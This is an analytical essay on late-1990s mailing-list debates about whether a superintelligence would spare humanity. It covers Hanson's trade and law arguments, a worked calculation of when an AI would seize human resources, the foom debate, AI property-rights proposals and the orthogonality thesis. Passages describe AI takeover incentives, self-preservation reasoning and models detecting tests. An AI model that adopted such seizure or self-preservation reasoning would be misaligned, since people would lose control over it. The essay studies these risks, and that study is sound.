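In November Lyle Burkhead offered a different kind of reassurance, asking Musick to generalize the idea of a machine. Governments and corporations are also human creations, he wrote, and people can't always control them. They make many things, including more intelligent machines. He gave Sun Microsystems as an example and said it was no threat to him. He thought a war with robots was possible but unlikely, and doubted that Musick's programme of self-transformation would help much in one. Nobody could survive such a war alone, he argued, so people would have to belong to an army, which he counted as another kind of machine.

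Six days later, Burkhead (1996) took the comparison further in *The Power of Symbiosis*. Musick had calmed down by then and was describing how advanced beings would gain power through cooperation. Burkhead replaced "being" with "corporation" in the description to show how well it fitted. He concluded that an advanced being would be the same thing as a corporation, and that it was an illusion to think such a being could exist without humans inside it.

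In the altered passage, however, powerful corporations would hire humans for various tasks only "as long as there wasn't a more efficient device" for the job. A corporation can replace many of its workers with devices, but its owners and customers are still people. An AI might not need people as workers, owners or customers. Burkhead's comparison is reassuring only if it would need them, which he asserted without argument.

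### Whether the AIs would police each other

Clemmensen and Bostrom both argued against the idea that AIs would police each other. Clemmensen objected that the first AI to start improving itself could be out of reach within weeks. A message in the September thread "Darwinian Extropy", probably Clemmensen's, pointed out that primitive versions of the self-improvement loop already existed. A computer maker uses its own computers to design the next ones, and a software shop builds new tools with its old ones. The writer thought these loops had not led to runaway improvement because they were not focused on improving themselves and their parts were too loosely connected.

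Bostrom's objection, that later AIs might inherit the first one's values and so have no wish to stop it, also applied if progress was slow. Its strength depends on which values they inherit. If the first AI wants as much computing power as possible for itself, a descendant with the same motive will want that power for itself instead, so the two are rivals and might well restrain each other. If the first AI wants there to be no humans, its descendants want the same outcome and have nothing to fight about. Bostrom had the second kind of value in mind.

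Rivals don't necessarily protect third parties. The European powers competed fiercely in the late nineteenth century and still divided up most of Africa. AIs that police each other could likewise keep the peace among themselves and divide up the Earth, so Hanson needed a further reason for them to include humans in that peace. In 1996 he gave none beyond saying that AIs should be part of human institutions from the start.

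### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that an SI can either go on trading with humans or seize the resources they use. Trading is worth $T$ to it. The seized resources would be worth 50, and the fight would cost 10. With probability $p$, the police or rival AIs stop the SI. In that case it gets nothing and also loses its own property, which is worth 100. On average, taking is therefore worth

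$$50(1 - p) - 10 - 100p$$

Let $T$ be 45 while people are useful and 2 once they are not. Let $p$ be 0.5 while rival AIs are about level with the SI and 0.05 when it is far ahead of them.

| | Value of trading | Value of taking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People useful, rivals level | 45 | −35 | Trade |
| People not useful, rivals level | 2 | −35 | Trade |
| People useful, rivals far behind | 45 | 32.5 | Trade |
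| People not useful, rivals far behind | 2 | 32.5 | Take |

With these numbers, the SI does better by taking the resources only if people stop being useful and it gets far ahead, so Clemmensen's argument needs both his point about usefulness and his point about speed. While trade is worth 45, trading is better even if there are no police, because the resources are worth only 40 after losses from the fight. Once people are no longer useful, taking the resources becomes better as soon as the SI's chance of being stopped falls below about 25%.

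Suppose instead that the AI is enslaved, so it owns nothing and earns nothing from trade. Against evenly matched rivals, rebellion is worth 25 − 10 = 15 and obedience is worth nothing. The police and the prize are the same as before, but the AI rebels because it has no property or trade income to lose. This is probably the best argument for Hanson's condition that AIs should not be slaves.

How much the SI could gain also matters. If it learns to get ten times as much out of the same matter, human resources are worth 500 to it. Taking them is then worth 190 despite a 50% chance of being stopped, which is more than it would get from trading with useful people. However, its own property would presumably become ten times as valuable too. With 1,000 at risk, taking is worth −260 and the SI goes back to trading. So a very capable AI could be fairly safe if AIs already owned much more than humans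 did, because it would be risking much more than it could gain. A malicious AI would be harder to deter, since it would count the harm to humans as a gain.

### The 2008 debate

In 1996 Hanson gave one sentence to the claim that no AI would be far ahead. He defended it at length in late 2008, in blog posts arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also been on the list and was by then an AI theorist. They debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

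Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It keeps the improvements secret and repeats the process until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool closely resembles the tool shop in the 1996 message, but Hanson used it as a reason for doubt.

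Hanson tested the idea against the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was early, skilled and working on the most powerful invention of the century, but it didn't come close to taking over anything, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what UberTool could not.

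Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger when earlier wins help with later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from each other, share standards or can copy each other's work. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign.

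Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the mind doing the improving. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, in which case rivals could not catch up just by copying its ideas.

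Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that good tools are not enough, but much weaker evidence about minds that can redesign themselves, since Hanson had no such mind to test. Yudkowsky also insisted on distinguishing power from values, because an AI stronger than all the others could still be kind. Hanson thought an AI that strong would be dangerous mainly because nobody could restrain it.

### Hanson's position after the debate

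Hanson (2009) returned to institutions in *Prefer Law to Values*. He had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted, and most seemed to prefer weak, stupid ones that would stay below them in status. At a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, most of some two dozen experts had wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing. He argued that people who have to move to another country look for people they like, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, rather than choosing a country by how its inhabitants answer a survey about their values.

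He divided the future into two periods. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want capable, law-abiding robots as partners. Later, people will have few skills to offer and will be like someone choosing a country to retire to. They will need robots that respect their property, and income from that property should buy them a comfortable life on the edge of a very rich and strange world.

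The second period is a big change from Hanson's 1996 argument that people are safe partly because everyone needs each other. Clemmensen had answered that an SI would soon stop needing people. By 2009 Hanson accepted something like that answer but thought humans could be safe anyway. The retirees are protected because robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. This matches the row of the worked example where people are not useful and rivals are level.

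Several readers objected. One argued that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other good values too, so there is no need to choose between them. Another asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that the law would have to prevent any single power from taking control. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agreed with Hanson that trade works well between people who each want good things for themselves. But it pointed out that the hope was for an AI that wanted good things *for humans*, which would be worth far more than a trading partner. This seems right, though law could still be useful as insurance in case the engineers get the values wrong.

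In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson traced the worry about robots' values to an old fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, he argued, so it probably made sense to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, and he thought robots only need to be similar enough to humans to use them. Hanson was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who he thought had an "unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". An old fear of strangers may explain why people worry about robots' values, but it can't show whether the worry is justified.

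His expectations about timing also made him less worried. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone closer to Yudkowsky's view, quotes a forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. A decade should give rivals time to keep up, but faster growth makes any remaining lag more serious. A rival one year behind is about 5% behind if everything doubles every fifteen years, and sixteen-fold behind if it doubles every three months.

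Hanson later described the disagreement largely in terms of prejudice. According to Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Hanson thought the best single explanation of why opinions differ was that some people "other" the AIs more, meaning that they treat them as an alien group to fear and control. Carlsmith granted that there was a real tension here but questioned whether fear of something powerful and uncontrolled is always the bad kind of othering. Hanson published a post titled "Don't Other AIs" on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, on 25 September 2026.

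### Property rights for AIs

Hanson's reassurance in 1996 covered only AIs that were free and could own property. Thirty years later the law still doesn't treat AIs that way, and some writers want to change it to keep humans safe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides can gain from peaceful dealings. Corporations already have these rights, so Burkhead's comparison has returned as a legal model.

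Guive's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, makes a similar proposal, but Guive says Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. Guive's version is meant to work when human labour is worthless, which makes it closer to Hanson's retirees. Guive asks why the other forty-nine states don't expropriate Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion of wealth and could not win a war against them. It is partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but Guive thinks it is mainly because seizing everything would make every other owner fear being next. AIs with property would have the same fear. If a revolution was risky enough, even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to work, invest and buy them.

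Guive gives three cases in which this would fail. A single AI that could defeat everyone would not need property rules. Neither would AIs that coordinate almost perfectly, because the rules exist to solve coordination problems. The AIs could also settle on a rule that protects only AIs. Guive puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by AI improving its own software at 5–10%, because computing hardware would be fixed during it and the AIs would have to produce all the new data themselves. If the true chance is much higher, the proposal offers much less protection.

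The most worrying possibility may be a rule that protects only AIs' property, because one group's property can be secure while that group robs another. When the United States removed the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, white owners didn't lose confidence in their own titles. Guive answers that the removal hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the Indian Wars got worse. That harm was real, but not large enough to stop the removal. The essay's clearest example of total expropriation that benefited the takers is Tasmania, where Europeans with vastly better technology suddenly met an isolated people who had no authorities to negotiate with. Guive concludes that humans are safer if many different AIs develop gradually inside mixed organizations, which is close to what Hanson recommended to More.

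All of this assumes that the institutions survive. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns that AI may concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people reinforce those institutions' local foundations. An AI's chance of being stopped could then fall even if all the AIs remained evenly matched, because the courts and governments meant to stop it had become weaker.

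## The reply that a smarter mind would be a kinder one

Hanson's reply required only that AIs have something to lose, not that they be nice. Other members thought, for different reasons, that an AI's great intelligence would by itself keep people safe. Eric Watt Forste expected a superintelligence to have too many interests to spend its time on destruction. Billy Brown expected it to have no use for the atoms in people's bodies. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a clever enough mind would discover what is really right and act on it, but he would not promise that this would turn out well for humans.

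### Forste and the competing projects

In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) answered Bostrom's scenario of a single malicious AI. He accepted that such a machine could steer a society with reasonable-sounding suggestions, since books by ordinary humans had already caused so much turmoil. He also accepted that it could destroy civilization if that was its main purpose. But he doubted that a superintelligence would keep such a purpose. He expected it to have many other projects, many of which would go better with human cooperation. Destroying civilization would get in the way of those projects, so even a basic wish to destroy would soon lose out to them.

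Forste drew an analogy with human bloodlust, which usually loses to the desires for sex, money and the kind of power that other people grant willingly. In a modern society, a taste for violence makes those desires harder to satisfy. He expected greater intelligence to strengthen this effect. He thought a really ambitious mind would be bored unless it was running many unrelated projects at once, as many of the brightest people already did. He allowed that he might be "being an ostrich about this" and asked for solid counterarguments.

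Clemmensen answered the next day with his superintelligence that wants all the computing capacity it can get. This machine has no wish to destroy anybody, so its other projects have nothing to suppress. Having many projects may even make things worse, because all of them can use more matter, whereas a wish that belongs to only one can lose to the rest. Suppose a superintelligence has ten projects, and each would gain one unit from the matter people occupy. Three of them also depend on human help and would lose two units each without it. Clearing people away would then gain ten units and lose six. If seven projects needed human help, the loss would be fourteen and people would be safe. Forste's argument therefore depends on how useful people remain, which he and Clemmensen were already disputing over Hayek.

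The comparison with bloodlust has another weakness, which Forste nearly identified himself. He noted that the effect in humans depends on how routine violence is in their society. Violence is a bad way to get rich where neighbours can retaliate and courts can punish it. A machine far more capable than everyone else would not face that pressure, however many interests it had.

### Brown and the supply of atoms

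On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky called humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Brown replied the next day that he had heard lots of scary stories about the Singularity but "nothing that even comes close to making sense".

Brown considered two cases. If intelligence is easy to increase, a *seed AI*, a fairly simple AI built to rewrite and improve itself, could quickly become a Power on its own. It would move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before people noticed the change. Brown did not claim to know what it would do then, but he could not see it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". If intelligence is hard to increase, there would never be a single Power, only a society of different minds improving themselves as a group. He thought a disaster even less likely in that case.

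Bostrom replied, "Why not?" He argued that if the Power was even slightly better off with the atoms than without them, everyone could die unless people had been wise enough to make sure the Power was ethical.

Bostrom's argument is stronger. Brown's holds only if a Power would gain less from ordinary matter than the effort of collecting it, and that effort might be tiny. Prosaic atoms could still be useful to a Power, just as trees are still useful to people who have nuclear reactors.

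Brown's argument would be stronger if the Power had a reason to go away, and Yudkowsky had already suggested one. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) listed ways in which humans and superintelligences might both continue to exist. In one, which he called "leakage", our universe is inhospitable to such minds and easy to escape, so they leave humanity with an untouched world. He gave this a moderate probability. It depends on undiscovered physics, and the Power would have to use ordinary matter until it found the exit. Brown assumed that this stage would be too short to notice, but a short stage could still do harm.

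Less than four months earlier, Brown (1998) had asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all, and called it an "*extremely*" dangerous undertaking. His March post does not mention this earlier view.

### Yudkowsky's objective morality

Unlike Forste and Brown, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be good in a strict sense. His reasoning started from a distrust of human motives. On 2 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) described human desires as left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and serving evolution's goals, not people's own. He argued that even someone who puts survival first is only obeying "a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought goals could be correct or mistaken, much as perceptions can, so choosing the wrong goal was like having a hallucination. He expected a greater intelligence to see more accurately which goals were correct. He wrote that all that mattered was that it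 should exist, and "After that, I've handed over the responsibility."

In March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that above some level of intelligence, higher than any modern human has reached, "it becomes possible to see the objectively correct moral decisions". He denied that this meant might makes right, arguing that the superintelligence would be using reasoning that anyone smart enough would agree with.

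For this to be a reason not to worry, four things have to be true:

1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone happens to think.
2. A superintelligence would find out which.
3. Finding out would move it to act accordingly.
4. What is right includes keeping humans.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the conclusion only about 41%. Yudkowsky treated the first three as bets rather than certainties and left the fourth open, which roughly explains how he could believe in moral truth and still call the outcome a coinflip. In December 2004, after he had changed his mind, he recalled having been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs". Unless benevolence can include killing everyone, that is a stronger view than the one he expressed in these posts.

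### Whether moral truth exists

*Singularity Analysis* contains a short version of Yudkowsky's argument for ignoring the possibility that nothing is right or wrong. It argues that a superintelligence certain that all goals have zero value would stop acting, and that this possibility "cancels out" when people decide where to put their effort.

The cancelling works as follows. Let $p$ be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let $V(a)$ be the true value of doing $a$. If nothing matters, every action is worth zero. The difference in expected value between two actions $a$ and $b$ is then

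$$p\,[V(a) - V(b)] + (1-p)\,[0 - 0] = p\,[V(a) - V(b)]$$

A small $p$ makes the difference smaller but never changes which action is better. So a person can act as if life has meaning without believing that it does. Nobody knows what $V$ is, but a superintelligence might find out, so people should build one.

The flaw is in the list of possibilities. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" are not the only two options, because a goal can have value to one agent and none to another. Suppose that this is true with probability $r$, and that $S(a)$ is what doing $a$ is worth to the person deciding. The comparison becomes

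$$p\,[V(a) - V(b)] + r\,[S(a) - S(b)]$$

and the new term does not cancel. Fabulich gave the example of an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may rate this as good while Fabulich rates it as bad, and if value is relative to the agent then both are correct. In that case Fabulich should not help anyone build the AI. Yudkowsky could still reply that $p$ is large and $r$ is small, but then he would have to argue for those sizes, when the attraction of the original argument was that the odds didn't matter.

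Fabulich's objection was somewhat familiar to Yudkowsky. On 12 January 1999, when a list member said every definition of objective morality seemed circular, Yudkowsky proposed the definition "the set of choices made by an SI". He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choice, or at least all rule out some choices as objectively wrong. He dismissed subjective morality as no more sensible than subjective physics. But he also said he did not necessarily believe in objective morality, only that his best course was to act as if it existed.

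His definition makes the argument look much safer than it is. If "moral" means whatever a superintelligence chooses, then a superintelligence will be moral by definition, and people learn nothing about what will happen to them. The definition also can't establish whether different superintelligences would choose alike, which is a question of fact.

Few others on the list seem to have shared the premise. In March 2000 a member whose name is missing from the archive wrote that virtually nobody there except Yudkowsky believed in absolute morality, and that most members thought the idea incoherent. D. den Otter, who wanted to upload himself before any AI took over, put objective morality in the same class as the tooth fairy. He wrote that goals depend on the observer and, as far as anyone knows, can't be any other way.

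Bostrom was an exception in his willingness to talk of moral truths, and he objected to Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody knows what they are. On 4 December 1998 Bostrom wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know a few simple moral truths, one of them might be that everyone now alive should have a chance to survive the Singularity. It would then be right to wait a year for it if waiting greatly improved everybody's chances. Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying only that such torture was, with at least 90% probability, "not right", though he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer".

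### Whether a superintelligence would find it

If moral facts exist, it is fairly natural to expect a much better thinker to know more of them. Bostrom more or less granted this. Den Otter didn't, and asked how an AI could ever be sure it had found real moral facts.

Yudkowsky's answer was that failing to find something is also evidence. Once an AI is so capable that it would probably have discovered any objective morality there is, the lack of a discovery should lower its confidence that there is one. With invented numbers, suppose the AI starts at 50%, and would have a 90% chance of finding moral truth if it existed. After an unsuccessful search its confidence should fall to

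$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

The 90% figure is difficult to use because the AI has to know how good it is at finding a kind of fact that nobody has verifiably found. Den Otter concluded that objective morality would always be "just an educated guess", and that the search for it may never end if intelligence can keep growing without limit.

Kathryn Riley raised the possibility of error more directly in December 1999. On the 12th, in a thread called "purpose of AIs", Yudkowsky had written that the goal was to create something so much smarter than a human, in everything from science to philosophy, that "the AI is a better judge than we are". Riley was puzzled and asked how people would know when the AI was mistaken if they always assumed it was the best judge. She also asked whether Yudkowsky would fight the AI or willingly die for the greatest good if it decided,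 through wisdom or a flaw, that the human race should not exist.

Yudkowsky replied that Riley was picturing an overgrown computer program. If humans had any chance of outthinking or resisting the AI, he argued, it was not a Power. This reply addressed the AI's ability, but Riley had asked whether it would be correct. A superhuman mind may still make mistakes, and they would do more damage if nobody could detect them.

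He did answer the question about dying, saying he would lay down his life, "as if it mattered". If he somehow fought the Power and won, he argued, his own mind would grow beyond mortal limits over trillions of years of subjective life. Once he was intelligent enough, he would decide to commit suicide and bring back the original Power, or something like it, so winning would only have wasted time and computing power. This reasoning assumes that any mind, wherever it starts, will reach the Power's conclusion if it grows enough, and Riley was asking whether anyone had grounds to think so.

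### Whether knowing what is right is enough

The most important exchange took place over four days in December 1998. Bostrom had said that people might have a moral duty to make sure that they survived the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied on the 4th that if human survival is moral, superintelligences will follow the same reasoning and can be trusted to secure it. If the reasoning is wrong, they won't be bound by it, and nobody should want them to be. He acknowledged that this argument would fail if superintelligences were not bound by morality at all. In that case, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way to find out except by trying.

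Bostrom addressed this gap in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on 6 December. He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he could see no level of intelligence above which that becomes impossible. He was willing to agree that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but whether it is motivated to act on that knowledge "is a different question". He concluded that the builders should give it strong moral drives.

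Yudkowsky called Bostrom's remedy "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people would get the values wrong, or that two of the values would conflict. A rigid definition of "human", for example, might leave people alive forever but forbidden to upload or even relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looks for correct answers, so that its builders' early errors might cancel out, whereas he thought they would build up under fixed values. These are serious objections to Bostrom's remedy, but they don't show that knowing the good makes a mind pursue it. If it doesn't, an AI that looks for correct moral answers may find them all without being motivated to act on them.

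On 7 December Bostrom (1998) distinguished understanding morality from wanting to follow it. Understanding it would not be the hard part, because a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and "right" and how they intend to apply the words. Its makers would have to define a moral system that greatly values human survival, and then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. His answer to what would happen if they got it wrong was "Then possibly we're fucked." The next day he told John Clark, another member, that the trick was to choose values such that superintelligences would not *want* to hurt people. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," Bostrom wrote. Hanson had told him almost the opposite in 1996.

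On 11 December, in an argument with Hanson, Brown defended the link between morality and action. Humans, Brown argued, choose goals by logic, emotion or impulse, and morality restrains them only some of the time. Brown saw no reason to build an AI like that. Many mechanisms could generate possible goals for it, but a single system would choose among those goals and enforce every restriction. Brown thought an AI with such a "unified will" would never knowingly violate its own ethics.

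This argument addresses only the wickedness of someone who sincerely believes something is wrong and does it anyway. An AI could know what humans call wrong, or even what *is* wrong, without ever adopting a rule against it. Brown's AI obeys whatever ethics it believes in. If it believed in the wrong ones, a unified will would make it more dangerous, because it would have no conflicting sympathies to hold it back.

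In a message directed at Bostrom on 25 February 1999, Yudkowsky made an argument that did not depend on objective morality. An AI's choices come from its reasoning, he argued, so they will shift as its knowledge and intelligence grow, and a perfectly constant goal system is a "chimera". He thought superintelligences probably would not have separate goals at all, and would pay little attention to any they started with. If this is right, it undermines Bostrom's plan, but it also undermines the hope that smarter minds will be kind, because minds whose goals drift need not all drift to the same place. The argument also leaves out a reason for an AI to resist the drift. An AI that wants something can usually foresee that it is less likely to get it if it stops wanting it.

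Den Otter reached the same worry by a different argument in March 2000. He argued that a superintelligence has to stay alive to do whatever it wants to do, and that staying alive requires control over its surroundings. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so it will rank them by threat and usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that selfishness is a product of evolution and that an AI would have no point of view of its own to favour. It would be as likely to favour den Otter, or a quark somewhere, as itself. Den Otter thought that a mind with no bias would "just sit there and do nothing". He is right that an AI could have a reason to survive without an evolved survival instinct, and Clemmensen had made a similar point about intelligence in 1996. But den Otter goes too far in expecting every mind with goals to become completely selfish, because an AI could protect itself only as far as some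 unselfish goal required.

Yudkowsky later diagnosed the error himself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he recalled thinking of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that derived a "should" would be bound by it. He had never explicitly noticed his further assumption that a logic able to compel any mind would be the same thing that humans mean by "right". Even if such a logic existed, the two could differ.

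### Whether what is right includes keeping humans

A critic can accept the whole argument so far and still be afraid. An unnamed member made this point on 17 March 2000, in a thread called "Otter vs. Yudkowsky". "A moral Power may wipe us out," the member wrote, and if it did, Yudkowsky would have to call the result correct. The member knew of nobody else who found that comforting.

Yudkowsky did not really dispute it. In the same thread he told den Otter that if the two of them were vastly greater minds, and a third, objective mind decided they needed killing, "we would agree and commit suicide". He had also considered postponing the problem by having a seed AI pause before it became clever enough to discover objective morality, upload everyone, and allow them a couple of thousand subjective millennia of fun before it went on. He gave up the idea because the AI, unsure whether pausing was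 right, would reason that it would know if it upgraded itself a bit further. Such a pause would appeal only to someone who thought the discovery might go badly for people.

He did give some reasons why a superintelligence might keep humans, but they had little to do with kindness. In his message of 25 March 1999 he imagined that other races in the universe might learn or deduce that superintelligences kill their creators, and be scared off having a Singularity of their own. Even if only one race in a septillion could find this out, he thought it would be logical to devote an octillionth of the available resources to running humans. He added that he would then kill himself to free his share, unless even that might deter other races. *Singularity Analysis* includes a similar bargain, in which superintelligences donate a quintillionth of their capacity to the race that made them, and rates its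 probability as low.

In 1996 Bostrom suggested in brackets that people should perhaps let a superintelligence annihilate them if every sufficiently intelligent being came to value that. By December 1998 he wanted to put human survival first even if doing so was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive", and he would not vote for people to engineer their own martyrdom. As insurance, he also gave Yudkowsky a moral argument for keeping humans alive. Supporting a few humans who refused to upload would take little of the universe's resources. If human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be an enormous wrong.

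The insurance argument is hard for Yudkowsky to reject, because he said that he did not know what was right. Yet on 6 December he had called it immoral to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans, as immoral as torturing children to death and "with a much higher certainty of evil". Two days earlier he had declined to say for certain that torturing innocent people for fun was wrong. Since he was that unsure about morality, he should not have been so sure that protecting humans was evil.

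### The later history of moral convergence

Bostrom later generalized his position in the December exchange into the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

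Bostrom drew support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. An AI might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be extremely good at reaching its ends without ever forming them. The thesis is therefore compatible with objective morality, but if it is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a mind will act morally.

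The thesis also claims less than people sometimes think. It holds that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence is possible, but we can infer little from that about how likely people are to build one. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect the AIs people make to be decent because of how they are designed and trained. Brown and Forste could have argued this, but their argument would then have depended on engineers and institutions, and a smarter mind would still not be kinder just for being smarter.

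Yudkowsky came to agree with Bostrom. His numbered statement of the AI-risk argument on Econlib includes the claims that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that *moral internalism* is false. Moral internalism is the view that judging something to be right necessarily gives one some motive to do it, so in 2016 he was denying what he had assumed in 1998. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a critical reply, readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other phrases too full of jargon to judge but assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. They don't mean quite the same thing, because internalism could be true and AIs could still fail to be nice, either because they never make moral judgements or because morality does not favour humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had been opponents in 1998, also became co-authors. Their paper *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*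 has a section on the challenge of making AI operate safely as it approaches human intelligence, which would hardly be a challenge if intelligence brought safety with it.

The idea that smarter machines will be better ones still has some defenders. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall offers it as an alternative to the scenario in which a psychopathic AI suddenly achieves universal dominance. He argues that humans have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will evolve "unselfish genes" and a "hyperhuman morality", free of humanity's animal heritage. If evolution produces this morality, Hall does not need Yudkowsky's moral facts. But evolution favours unselfishness only under certain conditions, such as when cheats meet their victims again or when cooperating groups outlast the others. An AI that became dominant suddenly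 would not have evolved under those conditions, so Hall's reassurance is weakest in the scenario it is meant to replace.

The appeal to humans has some merit. In his 2004 message, Yudkowsky complained that his parents and various other people had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or benevolence. He thought this was false of humans, and that arguing against it had set him up to make his mistake about AIs. A plausible reason for the difference is that most people already care somewhat about others, so learning more about who suffers and why often leads them to behave better. That knowledge wouldn't have the same effect on a mind that didn't care about suffering.

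Today's AI models are a poor test of whether a smarter mind would be kinder, because their developers train them to behave well while making them more capable. If a newer model behaves better, the reason may be more careful training, a better grasp of instructions, or an ability to tell when someone is testing it. A fairer experiment would vary only the models' ability and keep their training in conduct the same. Even then, the models would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Good results would support Bostrom's 1998 guess that a clever machine can work out what people mean by morality, but they would be much weaker evidence about a mind that had not learned from human writing.

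## The reply that the risk was worth taking

Yudkowsky gave humanity about even odds of surviving a superintelligence, yet he wanted to build one as fast as possible. He expected that people would otherwise destroy themselves in a war fought with nanotechnology. He argued this in March 1999 in the thread "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", which Fabulich had opened with his objection about spare parts. His most persistent opponent was den Otter, and the two kept returning to the subject for another year.

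### The case for hurrying

The argument started from dates that den Otter quoted in a reply on 25 March. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would most realistically become a Power in 2020, and that the nanotechnology war would come before 2015. His most optimistic date for Elisson, the AI he was designing, was 2006, and the earliest he expected the war was 2003. He thought a human could become the first Power in 2040, or 2025 at the earliest, because this would require much more advanced nanotechnology. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it".

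On the realistic dates, AI would arrive at least five years too late, so its builders would have to hurry. Yudkowsky told den Otter that if he had to choose between a Power and "ravenous goo", meaning nanomachines that eat everything to make copies of themselves, he would gamble on the Power, because it might be benevolent and the goo certainly would not spare anybody. He concluded that, almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile, den Otter had "a better absolute chance" of getting what he wanted if he created an AI Power as fast as possible. Six hours later, in the coinflip message, Yudkowsky estimated that a good outcome from this gamble was ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined.

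Xiaoguang Li summarized the reasoning in October 1999, and Yudkowsky accepted the summary. It went roughly like this:

1. Destruction is easier than construction, and humanity has handled past technologies badly, so a nanotechnology war is virtually certain.
2. Powers that began as humans would be no more likely to be kind than Powers designed from scratch. If they kept their evolved emotions they would be inconsistent and untrustworthy, and if they lost them it would make no difference that they had once been human.
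3. AI is easier than enhancing humans, so anyone who wants enhanced humans to come first has to suppress AI research.
4. Building a Power before the war removes the near-certainty of destruction, although nobody knows what happens next.

Brown also wanted to go faster, but his reason was that people die every day, and more would die the longer it took to reach "practical immortality". He thought people had a very good chance of coping with advanced technology even without an early AI. His argument depends on the AI being fairly safe, but not on a war.

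Yudkowsky also wanted AI because he believed in objective morality. In August 1999 he wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, only to know whether he was rationally opposed to the people who wanted it to survive, and he thought he wasn't. His argument that the risk was worth taking could still be right, but he would have favoured building AI even if it had been wrong, which is a reason to check his estimates carefully.

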